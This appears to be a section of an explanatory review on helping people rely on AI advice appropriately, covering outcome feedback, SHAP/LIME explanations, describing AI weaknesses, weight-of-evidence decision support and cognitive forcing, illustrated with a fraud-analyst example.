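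In the pooled experiments, outcome feedback was associated with better results with explanations, but it hadn't been assigned at random. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned feedback in two experiments with 1,511 people in total.

Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event. They saw facts such as the couple's ages and how they had rated each other. They first judged 12 couples without help, the first two for practice, and then judged the same couples again with predictions from an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some participants also saw a SHAP chart of which facts mattered to the AI overall, or a LIME chart of which facts mattered for the couple in question. Half of each group learned the true outcome after every answer.

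The table shows how each addition changed the weight of advice and the error of the final estimates, in standard deviations. The figures are the midpoints of the published intervals:

| Addition | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
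| SHAP chart | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| LIME chart | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Outcome feedback reliably moved people towards the AI's predictions, but it significantly reduced their errors only in the first experiment. Neither chart significantly reduced errors, although no participant reported difficulty understanding the AI. The SHAP chart significantly affected the weight of advice in the first experiment, but this effect was not significant when the researchers changed how they excluded cases in which the first guess was already close to the AI's.

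Ahn and colleagues found that feedback made people's reactions more extreme, which helps explain why the weight of advice rose so much more than accuracy. The share of answers that moved past the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People tended to turn against the AI after its advice had made one of their answers worse. This is an overreaction if the AI is right about four times in five, because one mistake is weak evidence about the next case.

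However, moving past the AI's prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date. The outcome can only be 0 or 1, so someone who answers 70% will be off by 0.42 on average, while someone who answers 100% will be off by 0.30. The researchers scored accuracy this way, but they paid participants by squared error, which is lowest on average for an answer of 70%. After seeing several outcomes, people may have learned to give answers closer to 0% or 100%, which would raise the weight of advice even if they didn't trust the AI more.

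Feedback didn't make the charts detectably more useful in either experiment. This counts against the idea that people ignore explanations only because nobody tells them how their decisions turned out, but participants saw only ten couples, so they had little time to learn. The merchant's analysts would get far more practice, but the merchant could give them full feedback only by letting through some payments it would normally block.

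### Teaching people where the AI is weak

Users could also learn a model's faults faster if its developers described them. Berger and colleagues suggest that such guidance should help most when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. They report better joint performance when operators who had to keep responding to a changing system received explanations of the AI's weaknesses.

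*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports similar benefits from describing how a model performed on particular groups of cases. In studies with 225 people and three tasks, the descriptions helped people correct the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. The fraud analyst, for example, might be told that the model wrongly flags many genuine customers who are travelling. She would then know something about how often the score is right, which she can't learn from a list of contributions, and she would need to learn it only once instead of reading a new explanation for each payment.

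The information has to be easy to apply, though. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) put the AI's accuracy for similar individuals beside each prediction. It left out the tree of rules that divided cases into groups, on the grounds that the tree would overwhelm anyone unfamiliar with such diagrams. The accuracy figure could be misleading if there are few similar cases or if the pattern of fraud has changed since the test.

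People can also learn the wrong lessons from explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) reports an experiment with 160 people in which some of the AI's correct advice came with incorrect explanations. Participants learned faulty reasoning from these explanations, which continued to harm their performance after the AI was removed. Checking only whether the advice is correct would miss this harm. Explanations also had a lasting effect in the investment game, so a merchant that uses them to train new analysts should test the analysts without the model afterwards.

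### Evidence without a recommendation

All of these procedures help people respond to an answer the AI has already given. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that the AI often shouldn't give one. Under his approach, called evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven support, the user considers possible answers and the system shows the evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects melanoma could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then compare it with the evidence for a harmless mole. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

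One way to measure the evidence is the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis h and a fact e is

log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not h) ]

A fact's weight is positive if the fact is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose 30% of frauds but 10% of genuine payments come from new accounts. A new account then has a weight of log 3, or +1.10, in favour of fraud. If the addresses match in 50% of frauds and 80% of genuine payments, a match has a weight of log 0.625, or −0.47. If the two facts are independent within each group, their weights add up to +0.63, which multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.875 and raises the risk from the 15% average to about 25%.

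These numbers look much like the analyst's list of contributions, but they are more useful to her because they measure how far each fact should change her mind about fraud, rather than how far it moved the model's score. They still depend on good estimates of the probabilities, and the same evidence can be counted twice when facts are related.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested decision support based on the weight of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with it than with an AI recommendation or an AI explanation alone, and they relied less on the AI. They also rejected or missed slightly more good advice than people who got recommendations. The benefits outweighed this drawback in that experiment, but they might not with a more accurate AI, because departing from its answers would more often be a mistake.

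The approach probably differs less from giving a recommendation when there are only two possible answers. Evidence of fraud is then also evidence that the payment isn't genuine, so an analyst can recreate the recommendation by adding up the weights, as people given signed contributions already tend to do. A doctor choosing among several diagnoses has more to gain from the approach, because a single recommendation could stop her from considering the others.

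Comparing hypotheses also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests comparing hypotheses for important decisions by experts who have time to explore. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. Most of the merchant's payments seem to fall into this category, though a senior colleague could compare hypotheses for the few that analysts escalate.

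### Selecting which reasons to show

A system can also reduce the effort by showing fewer reasons, as people do when they explain things to one another. *Selective Explanations* (2023) tests this by collecting people's views on a small set of cases and using them to choose which parts of the model's reasoning to show. In one experiment, the participants themselves either criticised the model's reasons or gave their own. In another, a panel of similar people provided the views.

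Selective explanations showed promise in reducing overreliance and improving decisions, and people thought better of the AI. The researchers attribute some of the benefit to letting users give their own input. Someone who has just said which facts should matter may be better prepared to notice when the model uses others, so this could be another form of thinking first. Taking the input from a panel instead spares the user that work but loses this part of the benefit.

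Selection could also hide the most useful warning. If the fraud analyst considers the time of day irrelevant and the system leaves it out, she won't discover that it caused most of a high score. A safer display might fade the reasons she is likely to reject instead of removing them, or show how much of the score they account for. She would have a shorter list to read and could still see when a score depended mostly on factors she considered irrelevant.

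### Choosing which decisions to slow down

Procedures that make people think cost time on every case, but they help mainly when the AI is wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing added 19 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and cost about 5 points when it was right. If q is the chance that the AI is wrong, the average gain in points is

19q − 5(1 − q)

This is positive only when q is above about 21%. At the experiment's 25%, the gain is one extra correct answer per 100 meals, which could easily be due to chance. The 30-second delay would add 50 minutes of waiting over those 100 meals. If a system could pick out cases where the AI was wrong 40% of the time, the gain would be 4.6 correct answers for the same wait. These figures combine three designs and an estimated loss, so the benefit of being selective matters more than the exact threshold.

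Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, judging by the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation to think. The merchant already reserves its analysts for uncertain payments, and it could hide the score at first only for large payments near the point where approving and blocking cost about the same. The analyst has to read the payment anyway, so hiding the score while she reads might add much less than 30 seconds.
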